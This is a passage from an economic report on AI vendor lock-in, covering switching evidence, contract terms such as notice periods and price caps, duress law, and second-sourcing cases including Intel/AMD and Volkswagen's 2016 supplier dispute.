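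Verint used another AI model to grade the answers, and three people graded a sample of 146 to check how reliable that model was. On the company's own questions, the best automatic grader accepted about 91% of the correct answers but also about 38% of the wrong ones. The team adjusted its comparisons for these errors. A firm that skipped this step could easily choose a worse model and not find out until customers complained.

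The old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on the new models. The team rewrote it by hand and with two automatic tools, but no version was clearly better on both sets of questions. Amazon's tool appeared to make answers less accurate on one set.

Verint ended up with a cheaper and faster service that was at least as accurate, so the quality part of its exposure was zero or negative. That is encouraging for anyone running a similar product, but Verint was replacing a small, old model, and a customer using the newest one would have fewer equally good alternatives. A service that answers questions from documents is also easier to move than an agent that has permission to change records and make payments.

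### Moving prompts and memory between models

Laboratory tests suggest that some models produce more portable prompts than others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the shortest version that still worked on one model, then ran them on others. Prompts shortened with Google's Gemma 2 9B averaged 96.7% accuracy on five other models, and those shortened with a Mistral model averaged 88.8%. Prompts shortened with other models transferred less reliably. An organization could run a similar check before it invests heavily in tuning.

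Corrections for a particular model's mistakes are probably the least portable part of a prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that instructions adapted to one model's pattern of failures generally did not fix another's. A prompt that has grown through months of such corrections may therefore take more work to move to another model than a short one that only describes the task.

An assistant's accumulated memory can also be moved to a new model. *MIGRO* (2026) transferred an assistant's long-term memory through a series of Qwen upgrades and between models from different families. The new models answered questions from that memory better than with the other methods tested, and each avoided the 740 processing passes needed to rebuild it. The transfer had to account for differences in how models split words into pieces. *Don't Start Over* moved personalized soft prompts through a chain of five models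 without reusing the users' original data, with only a slight dip in performance at one step.

These results suggest that the loss of accumulated experience may be less permanent than it seems. However, the researchers used open-weight models, whose internals anyone can examine, and a customer of a closed model may not be able to use the same methods. The experiments also did not move a whole agent.

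### How often customers switch

The fastest observed switching is on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models and switch between them by editing one line. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version there lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks. Rival developers' newer versions took about four fifths of the share it lost in its first year. Buyers made half of their eventual adjustment within about five and a half weeks of a better option appearing.

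Most of the decline happened inside individual applications, so developers were replacing one model with another. But OpenRouter users have chosen a service designed for switching. The data don't include large enterprises with negotiated contracts, and Zhang and colleagues expect firms with carefully validated systems to move more slowly.

Even on OpenRouter, how quickly a leading version lost share depended on the type of work. It lost half its share in nine weeks in programming, 19 weeks in finance and 38 weeks in health, and did not measurably lose share in translation. An insurer's own pace would probably be closer to that of finance or health than to that of programming.

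A customer that upgrades to its provider's next model has not shown that it can leave the provider. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that new Claude Sonnet models mainly took business from earlier Sonnet models. Zhang and colleagues attribute only 10% to 14% of a version's decline to newer models from the same developer, or about a third when they allow for customers preferring to stay with that developer. Rivals are the main cause of the decline in both estimates.

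Demirer and colleagues also looked at firms' use of models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. By mid-2025, slightly more than half of these firms used only one model in a given month, down from over 75% two years earlier. Most firms that used several models sent more than 90% of their work to one of them, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure, so the data don't capture firms' use of Claude or Gemini elsewhere. A firm that used two OpenAI models also counts as using several, though it has only one provider. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and one at Amazon.

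*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Customers may be captive, but the study compared different models, and the expensive ones are often better. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model and found that a 10% lower price went with about 11% more use, though some of that response came from OpenRouter's software, which can pick a cheaper host automatically. The contrast still suggests that many customers pay more because they value a particular model, not only because they are stuck with it.

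### Why market shares can mislead

AI market shares can shift a great deal even when few customers change vendor, so these shifts do not prove that customers can leave. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. Only 11% of the technical leaders in its survey had changed vendor in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded with the same vendor and 23% had not changed models.

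Growth can explain how both are true. Menlo estimated that spending on access to models more than doubled in about six months. If a market doubles and all the new work goes to rivals, a provider's share halves even if it keeps every customer. A buyer can therefore learn much more from market shares about how hard providers compete for new work than about how easily it could move work already running.

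The same caution applies to the growth of open-weight models. Closed models had roughly 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). However, total use of these laboratories' models on the platform continued to rise.

Investors in AI companies paid for two of the most quoted surveys, and each survey put its investor's own company first. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, questioned 150 people at startups and large firms and found that Anthropic led with 32% of use. The venture capital firm a16z has invested in OpenAI, and its partners Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) reported in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that OpenAI led among 100 of the world's largest companies, with about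 56% of spending. The surveys measured different things at different times, so they could both be right.

Wang and colleagues are also the source of the widely repeated figure that 81% of large companies use three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. The figure includes models that companies are only testing. Together with the Azure data, it suggests that many firms have tried an alternative but far fewer could rely on it at short notice. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) uses the Menlo and a16z surveys to argue that firms add providers more often than they replace them.

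### What firms say about switching

Executives who have not yet switched AI vendors tend to be optimistic about how easy it would be. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) describes a survey of 542 American executives that the software company Zapier paid for in early 2026. Of the executives, 89% thought they could change vendors within four weeks. Two thirds had already tried to migrate, and 58% of that group said the attempt had failed or taken significantly more effort than expected.

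Respondents were more pessimistic in a survey that IBM ran with the research firm Oxford Economics. In that survey, 71% said that switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, as did 75% of those who had switched or tried to in the past two years. Moving core AI systems and applications would take at least six months, according to 56% of respondents. Executives estimated that moving their AI data to a different environment would take 145 days on average.

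The gap between four weeks and six months may be partly due to differences in the questions. Zapier asked about changing vendors, which respondents could take to mean switching chatbot subscriptions, while IBM asked about core systems. Both companies profit from concern about lock-in, since Zapier sells software that works with many models and IBM sells tools for running AI across different clouds. Their figures are most useful as a warning that estimates made before a trial are often too low.

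Individual users can switch AI systems much more easily than organizations can, because they only have to open another app, not rebuild something like a claims system. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 chatbot users had two or more assistants.

### Does close competition make lock-in small?

The optimistic view is that models are now so similar, and improve so quickly, that no provider can safely exploit its customers. Verint's experience and the OpenRouter data both support this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* concludes that switching costs slow customers down but are "not insurmountable", particularly when the difference in price and performance is large. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* also reported that companies were already wary of committing to one laboratory in case a competitor released something better.

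Others think dependence is moving from the model to everything around it. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, compares AI providers to the database company Oracle. Oracle's customers could move their queries to another supplier if they were written in SQL, the standard database language. But many customers had also written business rules in PL/SQL, Oracle's own extension, and leaving meant rewriting decades of code. Messer runs AI businesses and has a business interest in this argument, but the comparison is fair for agents whose instructions and connections work on only one platform.

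Wang and colleagues agree that switching costs are rising. They note that many OpenAI customers still use older models because those "work well enough", which could reflect lock-in or just satisfaction. Cloud services can add to these costs. CIO Dive reported that the European Commission thought Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses appeared to benefit from lock-in and high switching costs.

Zhang and colleagues found that coding applications replaced their models faster than any other group, which is a problem for the pessimistic view. But these figures show how easily the maker of a coding agent can change the model inside it. A company that uses the agent may still find it hard to leave the maker, which could then raise its own price.

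Both views can be partly right, as the insurer's case shows. If competition makes the next best model exactly as good as the present one, the $8 million quality advantage disappears. The insurer would still pay $9 million to move, and it would lose $12 million during the gap because the system it has to wait for is now worth more. The provider could therefore still demand up to $21 million. Competition between models limits what a provider can charge for better quality, but only a faster or cheaper move reduces the other $21 million.

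Lock-in is probably modest for a customer that uses a service to answer questions or process text and has tested an alternative. It is probably much larger for agents built deeply into a company's operations, because each extra month without a system would cost the insurer about $1.7 million. The evidence for this second judgment is weaker because it comes mostly from surveys by companies with products to sell.

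### How the measurement goes wrong

The most basic mistake is to compare only license fees, which misses the insurer's entire $27 million exposure. The insurer would pay $6 million a year for either model, so the exposure comes from moving costs, lost time and differences in quality.

A firm can also overstate its exposure by counting money it has already spent. If the insurer paid $15 million to build its present system, its exposure depends on how much of that work it would have to redo, not on the $15 million. Any work that carries over to the new model reduces the $9 million.

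Another error is to treat the second model on a public ranking as the next best alternative. Verint eliminated candidates in testing because of their format and speed, and regional availability shaped its final choice. A model that the firm has tried only in a demonstration is not yet an alternative either, so the estimate should include the time needed to connect it to the firm's records.

Firms may also assume that their old process will still be available. The insurer's calculation includes no value from the six-month gap, on the assumption that no work gets done. If staff could handle enough claims by hand during the gap to produce $8 million of net value, the ceiling would drop to $19 million. If those staff have moved to other jobs or forgotten how to do the work, counting on them would leave out a large part of the risk.

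Estimates also go out of date, because a new model can improve the alternative within weeks and each new connection to the current system makes leaving harder. IBM's guide recommends that companies report the time and cost of switching for their most critical systems. It makes sense to repeat the calculation before every renewal and after any major change.

Finally, exposure shrinks proportionally less than the time left in the period. With one year left instead of two, staying is worth $24 million to the insurer and leaving is worth $1 million, so the provider could still demand $23 million. The quality advantage has halved to $4 million, but the $19 million from lock-in has not changed.

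## Writing a contract that limits later demands

A contract can limit what a provider can demand, but it works best for events that the parties foresaw and that one of them could prove in court. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, explain that contracts leave many contingencies uncovered because clauses for them cost money to write and are hard for courts to interpret and enforce. Contracts therefore tend to be too rigid in some places and to leave room for cheating in others.

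Contracts for AI have both kinds of gap. Few customers who signed before June 2026 would have thought to cover an export-control order that took a model away from Americans. Other changes are easy to foresee but hard to prove. An insurer may notice that its claims system has become slightly worse at reading medical reports since an update, but struggle to show a judge how much worse it is or that the update caused the decline.

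Even a clear term may not hold, because the parties can always agree to replace it. This is useful when circumstances change, but it also lets a provider ask for a higher price mid-contract, and a customer that can't wait for a court ruling may agree. Some economists conclude that the party with the most at stake should own the asset, but most AI customers can't buy their provider.

### One game under five contracts

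How much protection a contract gives depends on its exact form. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, compared several forms with 960 participants. They used the game described earlier, in which a seller can pay 8 to adapt an item and raise its value to one buyer from 10 to 22, a joint net gain of 4. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the item, but no court can verify this, so the contract cannot make payment depend on it.

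Yao and colleagues added a version with a reference price when they had AI agents play the game. The predictions below assume that both sides care only about their own money and reason backward from the last move.

Without a contract, the buyer can offer almost nothing once the seller has paid for the investment, so the seller should not invest. Telling both sides that 15 is a commonly quoted price should not change this, because neither side has to trade at that price.

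Under a fixed-price contract, the sale takes place at 15 whatever the seller has done. The seller saves 8 by leaving the item as it is. The buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10, so it refuses to sign.

A firm option works better. The buyer can buy the item for 15 after seeing it, and if the buyer declines, there is no sale at all. The buyer will pay 15 for an item worth 22 but not for one worth 10, so the seller has to adapt the item to sell it, and earns 7 after costs.

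The renegotiable option is the same except that a buyer who declines can then make its own offer. The buyer can therefore let the option lapse and offer close to nothing for the adapted item, which leaves the seller no better protected than without a contract.

| Contract | Predicted to produce investment? | Human pairs that invested | AI games with investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 41.5% (22 of 53) | 0% |
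| Reference price of 15 | No | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | No | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0% (no buyer signed) |
| Firm option at 15 | Yes | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 100% |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | No | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0% |

The AI figures come from games between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and between two copies of Sol, with 288 games for each contract. The human figures come from a separate experiment that paid people real money, so the last two columns are only loosely comparable.

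People invested much more often under the renegotiable option than without a contract, although the theory predicts no difference. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the price named in a contract serves as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. A seller who expected 15 may reject an offer of 1 out of anger, and a buyer who anticipates this offers more. Other experiments support this explanation. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that contracts still acted as reference points when the parties could make informal agreements and revise their terms. In *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, Bartling and Schmidt (2012) found that an initial contract had a large effect when buyers and sellers renegotiated.

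The AI agents showed no sign of this. Yao and colleagues told 768 seller agents that they had already adapted the item and made them a low offer, and all accepted because they would have lost more by refusing. Dropping the instruction to maximize profit made almost no difference, and neither did explaining the game in ordinary business language. Across all the variants in which the buyer set the price or could ignore the option, only two of the 5,194 sellers who reached the decision invested.

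A company that lets AI agents negotiate its purchases should therefore not expect a named price to restrain the other side's agent unless the price is binding. It should also check who benefits from the price, because an investor with a strong bargaining position can be worse off with a contract that limits its reward than with no contract. In a further test, the seller named the final price. Every seller invested without a contract, because an adapted item sold for 21 or 22. None invested under the renegotiable option, because the buyer could insist on paying 15 for an adapted item, which left the seller 7 after costs, while an unadapted one still sold for 9 or 10.

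These games were one-off deals in which the agents could not exchange messages freely and renegotiation was limited to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Real suppliers usually have other customers. Caffarra and colleagues note that makers of critical car parts seem to have a strong hold over the car companies they supply but typically don't use it, because every car company would then avoid them. The exceptions they describe are suppliers in bankruptcy, which no longer care about their reputation. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that needs new business has a reason to treat its existing customers well, and that reason weakens if the provider runs short of money or decides to leave the market.

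### When the customer makes the investment

In the laboratory game, the seller invests and the buyer benefits, whereas in AI supply the customer usually invests for its own benefit. Contracts protect this second kind of investment better. According to Yao and colleagues' summary of earlier theory, options and damages for breach can protect an investment even when the parties are free to renegotiate, provided that the investment raises the investor's own payoff.

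Suppose an AI service is worth 10 to a customer, or 22 if the customer first spends 8 on integrating it into its work. Without a contract, the provider can charge almost 22 once the customer has spent the 8. If a contract fixes the price at 5, the customer gains 5 without integrating the service and 9 by integrating it, so it chooses to integrate. If the provider later asks for 15, the customer can refuse and keep paying 5.

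The customer must be able to keep the service running while it refuses, however, because a court may not enforce the price in time.

The fixed price also weakens the provider's incentive to maintain quality. In the laboratory game, a seller who would receive 15 in any case had no reason to improve the item. A provider with a guaranteed fee similarly has reason to cut costs, such as by tightening usage limits, slowing responses or serving a smaller model. The contract therefore needs to guarantee quality as well as price, in terms a court could check. The parties could agree at signing on a set of test cases and a minimum score that any later version must reach.

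### How long the commitment should last

The best-known evidence on how firms choose contract length comes from coal supply. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. The parties committed for longer at the outset, and relied less on repeated bargaining, when investments specific to their relationship were more important. Contracts were longer for power plants built beside a mine, which depend heavily on its coal, and for buyers in regions where they could buy little coal outside such contracts.

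This pattern alone does not prove that specific investment causes long contracts, since a utility may invest more because it already expects a long relationship. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem by comparing how American utilities bought coal before and after the 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which no single utility or mine had chosen. The results broadly supported the theory.

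Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) mostly confirmed the theory in a study of coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming. But although the theory predicts longer contracts for mines with more dedicated capacity, these mines had shorter ones. Utilities and mines that had dealt with each other before also signed shorter contracts. Experience with a partner may replace some of the protection of a long contract.

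The average length of coal contracts fell from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s, according to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*. Crocker and Masten describe the choice of length as a trade-off. A shorter contract frees both parties sooner from terms that no longer suit them, but it also means they must negotiate again sooner, when neither may have a good alternative.

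The trade-off favors much shorter commitments for AI customers than for coal buyers. A power plant can burn similar coal for decades, whereas model versions in Zhang and colleagues' data had a median life of 16 months. A customer that fixed its price and model for ten years would soon be overpaying for an obsolete model. A guarantee of enough time to leave would be more useful.

*Contracting on Time* (2005) presents a mathematical model that supports such a guarantee. A nine-month contract signed in January has only eight months of protection left by February, so the investor has less reason to invest as the end approaches. The parties could keep replacing the contract with a new one, but constant negotiation is expensive.

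An "evergreen" contract avoids this because it has no end date and a party that wants to leave must give a set period of notice, so the protection is the same every day. In the model, the right notice period leads the investor to spend the efficient amount and leaves nothing to gain from renegotiating. That period is always shorter than the fixed term that would have the same effect. The model has a seller who invests and a buyer who may leave for a better supplier, so it can't be used to calculate how many months' notice an AI customer should ask for. But an AI customer with a two-year contract faces the same weakness, because it has very little protection left in month 23.

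### Terms to negotiate

Lawyers who advise on outsourcing now recommend many of the same protections for AI. Morgan Lewis' *Digital Dependency and Key Considerations in Outsourcing Deals* lists rights to data and documentation, compatibility with other companies' systems, audits, emergency access and help with leaving. The firm earns fees from negotiating such terms. Its list does not rank them, and their value to a customer depends on what would make leaving expensive.

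#### Notice of withdrawal

A notice period is probably the most valuable term for a customer that needs months to move to another system. In the insurer example, six months' notice, with service continuing on the old terms, reduces the most the provider could demand from $27 million to $15 million. Each month of notice is worth $2 million because the present system yields $24 million a year after fees and the insurer would otherwise have no system during that month.

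Once the replacement is ready, each additional month of notice is worth much less to the insurer, only about $0.3 million, because the old system's sole remaining advantage is its higher quality. It makes sense to ask for as much notice as a trial migration suggests is needed, plus some margin for delays, and to use any remaining bargaining power on other terms.

Under the earlier assumptions about the chance and size of a demand, six months' notice reduces the insurer's expected loss over two years from $2.7 million to $1.5 million. The clause is therefore worth up to $1.2 million in higher fees or other concessions, and more if a large loss would threaten the company.

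The clause needs the words "on the old terms" because a provider that could triple its fee or halve the insurer's capacity during the notice period could make most of its demand immediately. A right to suspend the service at once for suspected misuse can also defeat the clause, unless the contract limits suspension to the user or activity concerned.

#### Guaranteed life of a model version

A clause requiring notice before the service ends does not help a customer if the provider keeps the service but replaces the model. The customer can ask the provider to keep a named version available until a certain date, and to run the old and new versions side by side long enough for the customer to repeat its tests.

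In a two-year contract, a guarantee matching the 16-month median would still leave eight months in which the customer might have to change versions. A longer guarantee could be expensive, since the provider would have to reserve computing capacity for an old model that few others want. The customer may do better to accept one version change and ask for a long overlap between the old and new versions.

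#### Price caps

A 10% cap on price increases would limit the insurer's extra fees to $1.2 million over two years. The cap should also apply to renewal, which is the obvious time for the vendor to demand more. The unit of price also matters. If the insurer pays by the amount of text and a new version of the system writes twice as much to settle the same claim, the insurer's bill doubles while the listed price stays the same.

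A provider whose costs rise sharply may stop serving the customer rather than honor a price cap, which is another reason to combine a cap with a notice period. The parties can also let the price rise with a published measure of costs, such as electricity prices.

Some familiar ways to prevent hold-up would make a customer's position worse. Caffarra and colleagues mention large advance payments, which protect a supplier that has built something for a buyer by giving the buyer something to lose too. An AI customer that has already spent heavily on integration would lose even more by leaving if it had also paid for two years of use in advance. It would gain more if the provider paid part of the integration cost, because the provider would then also have something to lose.

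#### Change of control

In *What if the company running your AI gets sold?*, Friesen (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that most specialized AI suppliers won't survive on their own this decade. A customer of such a supplier may therefore have to deal with a new owner, perhaps one of the customer's competitors. When negotiating the contract, the customer can ask for the right to leave without a penalty after a sale, and for the new owner to honor the existing terms for a fixed period.

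The customer may also be sold, as Cursor was before OpenAI gave notice. A company that might be sold should limit its provider's right to cancel because of a sale, or at least secure a notice period long enough to switch providers. Customers who reach a model through a reseller should ask what terms in the reseller's own contract apply to a sale, because their access depends on them.

#### Changes to usage rules

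A provider needs some freedom to change its rules, since people find new ways to misuse its models. A reasonable compromise is for the contract to list the customer's essential uses and let the provider restrict them only after notice, unless the law or an urgent danger requires faster action. If the provider restricts one of these uses, the customer should be free to leave and get back any money it has paid in advance.

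The contract can also set rules for later disagreements. Caffarra and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey in which an initial contract can prevent underinvestment by specifying which party has all the bargaining power in any renegotiation and what happens if the talks fail. Few providers would agree to the first term, but the second is more realistic. If the contract keeps the existing terms in force for six months after talks break down, neither side can use an immediate shutdown to pressure the other.

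#### Data and fine-tuned versions

A departing customer should be able to take its prompts, records, test results and training examples in a format that other systems can read. A right to export a fine-tuned version is of little use if the underlying model is closed. A fine-tuned open-weight model can run on another company's computers if the license allows it.

#### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds a copy of something and releases it to the customer if certain events occur. Morgan Lewis lists source-code escrow and, as an alternative, emergency access arrangements. For an AI model, the equivalent of source code would be its trained parameters, or weights.

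A provider of a frontier model has good reasons to refuse to put the weights in escrow, since they are among its most valuable assets and a leak would be irreversible. The customer would also need computers and staff to run the model, and its copy would receive no improvements. Escrow is most useful if a small supplier goes bankrupt. A demand for a higher price would not release the weights unless the contract listed it as a condition for release, which a provider would be unlikely to accept. For a large model, guaranteed access through a second cloud company may be easier to obtain than a copy of the weights, though it won't help if the provider can withdraw the model from every cloud.

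#### Help on exit

A departing customer may need the provider's engineers to explain how the system works and transfer its records. The contract should set out the tasks, timetable and hourly rates in advance. Otherwise, the provider can charge whatever it likes when the customer is least able to refuse.

#### When to ask

These terms are easiest to get before the customer starts building, while several providers are competing for its business. A customer that has already signed can regain some leverage by expanding in stages. Caffarra and colleagues cite research showing that gradual investment reduces hold-up because the investor can threaten to stop. For example, an insurer that begins with one type of claim can ask for better notice before it adds the next. A small customer that has to accept standard terms can at least compare them between providers and keep its most urgent work with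 the one offering the longest notice.

### Whether courts undo coerced terms

American courts sometimes cancel a price increase that a supplier obtained by threatening to stop deliveries, a tactic lawyers call economic duress. A well-known example is *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (Fuld, 1971), from New York's highest court.

In 1965 the Navy gave Loral a $6 million contract for radar sets, and Loral hired Austin to supply 23 of the roughly 40 gear parts needed for them. After winning a second Navy contract in 1966, Loral offered Austin only the parts for which it had made the lowest bid. Austin wanted the order for all 40. It also demanded higher prices under the first contract, even for parts it had already delivered, and stopped deliveries.

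Loral contacted all ten manufacturers on its list of approved suppliers. None could start delivering before October, which would have made Loral late with the radar sets due in September and October. The Navy could charge Loral for delays or cancel the contract. Loral gave in, and wrote to Austin that it was "left with no choice or alternative but to meet your conditions." After the last parts arrived in July 1967, Loral asked for its money back, about $22,250.

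Two lower courts sided with Austin, but the highest court ruled for Loral by four votes to three. Chief Judge Fuld explained that a threat to break a contract is not enough by itself. The victim must also show that it could not get the goods elsewhere and that an ordinary suit for breach would not have been an adequate remedy. It must make its claim promptly too, but the majority accepted Loral's delay of about a year because Loral had reason to fear that Austin would stop deliveries again.

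The three dissenters thought the lower courts were entitled to find that Loral had a choice. A trade registry listed many other suppliers, and Loral had approached only those it knew. The majority replied that a maker of sophisticated military equipment did not have to rely on unfamiliar firms.

An AI customer could face the same dispute, because dozens of models are on the market but it may have approved only a few for sensitive work. Dated records of which alternatives it tested and why they failed would help its case. A customer with a tested replacement would probably lose a duress claim, but it would also be much less likely to need one.

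The requirement that the threat be wrongful is a greater obstacle. Austin threatened to break a contract still in force, but a provider that declines to renew, or raises its price under a clause that permits this, is using its rights and probably commits no wrong. Duress law therefore mainly protects terms the customer already negotiated. A customer may have a claim if its provider ignores the prices and notice it guaranteed, but has little to enforce if it agreed to let the provider change anything at any time.

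Even a successful claim takes a long time. Loral paid the higher prices and won five years after Austin's threat, and a lower court still had to calculate the damages. A customer that was able to pay can recover money through the courts, but this does not keep the system running in the meantime. The decision applies New York law, and courts elsewhere may use other tests.

The case also matters to companies that sell services built on another company's model. Fuld cited authority that a subcontractor's failure does not excuse the main contractor. A company that promises its clients uninterrupted service may therefore owe them compensation when its AI provider stops supplying it, which lets the provider demand more. The company can reduce this pressure by promising its clients no more than the provider has promised it.

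### Government orders

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so no clause can require a provider to defy a lawful government order. When the directive of June 2026 shut off two of Anthropic's models, a long notice period would not have kept them running. The customer may not receive compensation either, since contracts commonly excuse a provider when the law prevents it from performing.

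A contract can still decide who pays for the interruption. The customer can ask for terms that let it stop paying fees and minimum charges from the first day, recover prepayments, and leave without a penalty if the order lasts longer than, say, 30 days. It can also drop any promise to buy only from that provider. Without such terms, a customer might have to pay for both a model it can't use and a replacement.

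Within the limits of the order, the provider can promise, for example, to tell customers as soon as it legally can, give them access to their records and offer an older model that the order doesn't cover. Escrow would do little good if the order applied to the model itself, because the order would probably also restrict anyone holding a copy.

A government customer can also use its public powers to apply pressure, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A supplier can try to negotiate compensation for early cancellation, which would at least cover investments made for that buyer, but it has to rely on constitutional and administrative law against threats to the rest of its business.

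## Using a second supplier

A second source is another supplier that can deliver the same input and that the customer already uses or has approved. Unlike a contract, it protects the customer even when the first supplier breaks its promises and no court can act in time.

A second supplier can also change a negotiation even if it is never used. In the insurer example, the provider could demand up to $27 million. If the insurer had a replacement ready to take over immediately at no extra cost, leaving would cost it only the $8 million difference in quality. A provider that knew this would gain nothing by asking for $20 million.

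A second source can be worth having even if it is worse than the first. *Strategic bi-sourcing* (Beladi and Mukherjee, 2008) shows that a manufacturer can profit from making some of an input itself, even at a higher cost than its supplier's, because this lowers the price the supplier charges for the rest.

### Volkswagen's stoppage in 2016

In August 2016, Car Trim stopped delivering seat covers to Volkswagen, and ES Automobilguss stopped delivering cast-iron gearbox parts. According to Automotive Logistics, the suppliers claimed that Volkswagen had demanded price cuts and canceled contracts without giving a reason or compensation. A German court ordered them to resume deliveries, but they did not.

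The suppliers reportedly wanted €58 million. New Equipment Digest's *Volkswagen and Parts Supplier Feud Affects 27,000 Workers* cites a Commerzbank estimate that stopping Golf and Passat production could cost up to €70 million a week, so a one-week stoppage could have cost Volkswagen more than the suppliers demanded. The final cost may have been lower, because carmakers can usually make up lost production later.

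Fortune (2016) reported that the dispute affected 28,000 workers at six of Volkswagen's ten German factories. The two sides settled within days without publishing the terms, though a German newspaper reported that Volkswagen had dropped its claims for damages. Volkswagen expected normal production by the following Monday.

Seat covers and gearbox castings make up little of a car's price, but Volkswagen could not sell cars without them. A supplier's leverage depends on what the customer loses when the part is missing. A second source for seat covers alone would not have helped much, because the gearbox castings would still have been missing. The parts came from two companies, but both belonged to the Prevent group, so one owner could stop both supplies.

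Outsiders can't easily tell who was holding up whom. If the suppliers' account is right, Volkswagen had used its own power as a buyer first. Volkswagen later ended its contracts with another Prevent company, which made seat structures, and a court in Düsseldorf ruled that Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi must pay damages, according to Sarajevo Times' *Prevent Group in Bosnia-Herzegovina welcomed the Dusseldorf Court’s Ruling*.

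### Why a supplier may invite a competitor

A supplier with no rivals may earn more by arranging for a competitor to enter its market later. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, consider customers who must pay setup costs before they can use a new product. These customers know that the supplier can raise its price once they have paid, and the supplier cannot convincingly promise that it won't. The prospect of a competitor gives them better reason to expect low prices. Farrell and Gallini find that this can increase the supplier's profit when setup costs are large. When setup costs are small, the supplier can usually earn just as much without the competitor.

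An example shows why the size of the setup cost matters. Suppose a service is worth $10 a year to a customer for two years and costs the supplier $2 a year to provide. The customer must first spend $6 on setup. It expects the supplier to charge the full $10 in the second year, so it will pay at most $4 in the first. The supplier makes a profit of $2 in the first year and $8 in the second. If the customer instead expected a competitor to push the second-year price down to $2, it would pay up to $12 in the first year. The supplier would again make $10 in total, so a low introductory price works as well as a competitor.

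Now suppose setup costs $14. Without a competitor, the supplier would have to pay the customer $4 to start. It probably can't, because people could take the money and never use the service, so the supplier would sell nothing. With a competitor due in the second year, the customer would pay up to $4 in the first year, and the supplier would make a $2 profit.

Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, makes a similar argument about quality. In this model, a contract can fix the price but not the quality, so buyers have no reason to believe a single supplier's promise of quality. If the supplier licenses competitors, they all have to compete on quality. Buyers then buy more, and the extra revenue can outweigh any increase in costs. Similarly, a customer that suspects an AI model has become worse but could not prove it in court can move its work to a second supplier,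 if it has one.

The closest equivalent in AI is publishing a model's weights under a license that lets other companies sell access to it. The developer then can't charge its existing customers much more than those companies do. Offering a closed model through several cloud companies is a much weaker commitment, because the developer may still be able to withdraw it from all of them. Even published weights cover only one version, and the developer can keep the next one closed, much as Intel did with its processors in the 1980s.

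### Intel's second source disappears

IBM would use Intel's processors only if Intel provided a second source, according to Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps*. Intel chose Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) as the second source. The article dates IBM's demand to 1986, but Intel and AMD signed their agreement in February 1982, so the demand must have come before then if it led to the agreement.

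According to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp.* (1994), Intel needed another producer for its 8086 chip and hoped to make the chip's design the market standard, which would guarantee sales of later versions. AMD had to give up a partnership with another chip maker, Zilog, and wanted to be sure that Intel would not cut it off from those later versions. Their agreement therefore ran for ten years, though either side could cancel after five with a year's notice.

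Each company could make chips the other had designed if it paid royalties and gave the other rights to its own products. A formula set the value of each product by its size and complexity. According to an exhibit to AMD's *Form 10-Q*, the designer handed over technical information, including a tape for producing the masks used to make the chip. AMD could then make a compatible chip without spending years working out the design itself.

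In mid-1984 Intel decided to be the only source of its next major processor, the 80386. It stopped accepting the products through which AMD could earn rights to the new chip. Intel hid this decision from AMD and the public, partly because it feared that fewer customers would choose the 80386 if they knew it would have a single source. Intel thus kept the benefit of promising a second source after deciding not to provide one.

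The plan worked for about two years. The 80386 became available in July 1986, but AMD did not produce its version until March 1991. The arbitration between Intel and AMD took four and a half years and 355 days of hearings. The arbitrator found that Intel had acted in bad faith, but also that the contract did not require it to accept the products AMD offered. He blamed much of the delay on AMD's "inertia" and refused to award the hundreds of millions of dollars it sought in lost profits. He did give AMD a royalty-free license to any Intel technology in its version of the chip, and the California Supreme Court upheld that award in December 1994.

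Computer makers that had relied on AMD as a second source were not parties to the agreement and could do little about this. An AI customer can avoid a similar surprise by rechecking its second source whenever either provider releases a new version. Since providers withdraw a typical version after 16 months, it will have to do this more often than a computer maker did in the 1980s.

### The competition between two fighter engines

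In the 1970s the US Air Force depended on Pratt & Whitney for the engines of its F-15 and F-16 fighters. The F100 had reliability problems, and the company was reluctant to fix them fully without more money, so Congress and the military paid General Electric to develop an alternative, the F110. The government spent more than $376 million on the new engine and $600 million to make the F100 more competitive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine* (2009).

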